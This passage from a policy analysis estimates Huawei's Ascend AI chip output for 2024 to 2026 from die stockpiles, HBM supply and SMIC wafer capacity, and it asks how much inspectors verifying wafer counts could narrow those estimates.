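Chip sales in 2024 and 2025 were a poor guide to SMIC's production because Huawei had a large stock of TSMC dies from the Sophgo orders described earlier. Patel and colleagues put the stock at more than 2.9 million dies. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs.

Those chips contain 2.0 to 2.2 million dies, depending on how many of the 2024 chips were 910Cs. If a quarter of the packages failed, Huawei would have used 2.6 to 3.0 million dies. TSMC's dies alone could therefore have been enough for nearly every Ascend that Huawei shipped in those two years.

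McGuire raises the same possibility, that SMIC made few or none of the 910-series dies. He points out that Huawei's 2026 chips have a lower performance rating than the 910C, as one might expect if Huawei had to switch from TSMC to SMIC. Epoch AI also thinks Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950 because it would depend more on SMIC. But Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. Public sales figures aren't enough to determine which account is more accurate.

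A wafer account that opened at SMIC in January 2025 would have missed all 2.9 million foreign-made dies, enough to make about 1.1 million 910Cs after packaging losses. The account's opening stock would also have to include any dies in Huawei's warehouses.

### How memory held back production

By 2025 Huawei had access to more dies than it could use. Patel and colleagues estimated that it could have made 1.175 million Ascends that year with unlimited HBM, instead of 805,000. For 2026, they forecast that Chinese-made HBM would support only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, while unlimited HBM would allow more than 5 million. They expected SMIC to produce 60,000 wafers a month. At CSIS's estimate of six chips per wafer, that would make only 4.3 million chips that year, even if every wafer carried Ascend dies. Patel and colleagues were probably assuming a better yield, since they thought SMIC could make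 tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them.

Imported memory filled part of the gap. Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks of 16 GB each before US controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent went to Huawei, giving it 166.4 million GB. It then subtracts the 121.6 million GB that Huawei needed, including packaging losses, for about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025. The remaining 44.8 million GB is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

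This is a small material balance, and the result is sensitive to the opening stock. If Huawei got 70 per cent of the stacks, enough would remain for only 150,000 chips, compared with 410,000 if it got 90 per cent. An inspector with access to the warehouse could count the stacks instead.

Epoch AI estimates the year's output from the memory available, without starting from SMIC's wafers:

| Chip in 2026 | Units | Memory |
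|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that isn't HBM, possibly from the Chinese maker CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled HBM, plus an allowance for HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

The total is 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. The smuggling figures are the weakest part because Epoch AI infers them from unusually high revenue at two distributors. Epoch AI itself calls them highly speculative.

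Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for the leading AI systems, and expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. But Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage at which an AI system processes a user's input, where slow memory reduces performance less. An inspector who relied only on an HBM limit would have missed half of the estimated output, while a wafer limit would have included it.

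### Which estimates held up

Nobody has published an audited count of Ascend chips, so the best available check is to compare the early forecasts with later estimates and reports. For 2025, Mizuho's 700,000 and SemiAnalysis's 805,000 are close to Epoch AI's later figure of 800,000. Epoch AI's figure isn't fully independent of SemiAnalysis's, because Epoch AI uses several of SemiAnalysis's supply estimates. McGuire's high case for 2025 was also 800,000, though he regarded it as very aggressive.

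Kessler's 200,000 now looks much too low as a total. He described it as Huawei's production capacity, so it might be less wrong if he excluded chips with TSMC dies, but the published testimony doesn't establish whether he did. Bloomberg's report that Huawei had about 300,000 910Cs for 2025 is also hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's 653,000.

For 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million is halfway between McGuire's two cases, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship the same number. SemiAnalysis's forecast for Chinese HBM held up better than its forecast for total output. Its forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 chips is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000, but Epoch AI's estimate again uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's wafers.

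The wafer forecasts are more doubtful. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes a Chinese goal to increase 7 nm and 5 nm production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. That implies a starting point of about 20,000, less than half of what SemiAnalysis and Jefferies expected SMIC to reach in 2025. The article also puts China's combined capacity at 22 nm and below at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025. Capacity can exceed actual production, so these figures may not directly contradict each other, but outsiders still disagree about the number of wafers, which is the easiest figure for an inspector to verify.

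### The Ascend 950 in late 2026

RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported in March that Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 950PR chips that year. Mass production was due to begin in April, with full shipments in the second half. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gave the cloud service's launch dates as 30 September in China and 30 November elsewhere.

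Demand seems to have exceeded supply. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that it couldn't make enough chips, while bringing forward the training version of its next model, the Ascend 960, by three quarters. According to *Глава Huawei* (ServerNews, 2026), Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend chips were now outselling Nvidia's in China. That comparison gives little idea of how many chips Huawei made, because Nvidia's Chinese sales had collapsed.

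The newest evidence on memory is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. Downing (2026) reported in November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM from an unnamed source. Either the estimate is too high, or a supplier is making more than outsiders can see. An inspector who counted HBM only at the known makers would also miss any such supplier's output.

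Timing makes the 2026 figures harder to compare with wafer counts. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into packaged Ascend chips. Chips finished in December would come from wafers started around April, and most wafers started after that would become finished chips in 2027. When capacity is growing quickly, dividing one calendar year's chips by the same year's wafers would make the yield look worse than it is.

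SMIC may also no longer be the only source of dies. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* reports that the foundry Hua Hong could be making several thousand 7 nm-class wafers a month by the end of 2026. At 20 Ascend 950s per wafer, 3,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 730,000 chips a year, nearly all the planned output of the 950PR. Hua Hong may not achieve such a yield or make AI chips at all, but an agreement that covered only SMIC would leave out a potentially important plant. Tom's Hardware also reports that Huawei is adding two dedicated fabs of its own.

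### How much inspectors could narrow the range

The disagreements over the 910C can show how much a verified wafer count would help. Suppose outsiders know only that SMIC makes 20,000 to 50,000 advanced wafers a month, that between 10 and 100 per cent of them carry Ascend dies, and that 20 to 40 per cent of the dies work. They keep the 75 per cent packaging figure. Inspectors then verify an invented total of 35,000 wafers a month and, later, that a quarter of these carry Ascend dies:

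| What inspectors have verified | Lowest annual output | Highest annual output | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 144,000 | 7.2 million | 50 |
| Number of wafers | 252,000 | 5.0 million | 20 |
| Number of wafers and share for Ascend | 630,000 | 1.26 million | 2 |

Knowing the wafer count narrows the range by a factor of 2.5, and knowing what is on the wafers narrows it by a factor of 10. To halve the range again, inspectors would have to verify the yield, for example by checking rejected dies. A wafer count would help public analysts, but most of their uncertainty comes from information that a wafer account doesn't contain.

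An upper limit doesn't depend on the share. With the 38 per cent yield and 75 per cent packaging survival used earlier, the 60,000 wafers a month forecast for 2026 would supply about 7 million H100-equivalents if they all carried the Ascend 950. That is about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei, so this limit is looser than Alder's in the previous section but tighter than Birch's. It is less than a third of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia this year.

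If inspectors don't trust any claim about yield and assume that every die and package works, SMIC's limit rises to 26 million, slightly more than Nvidia's expected output. Whether they can rule out SMIC matching Nvidia in 2026 therefore depends on the yield they assume, even with the same verified wafer count.
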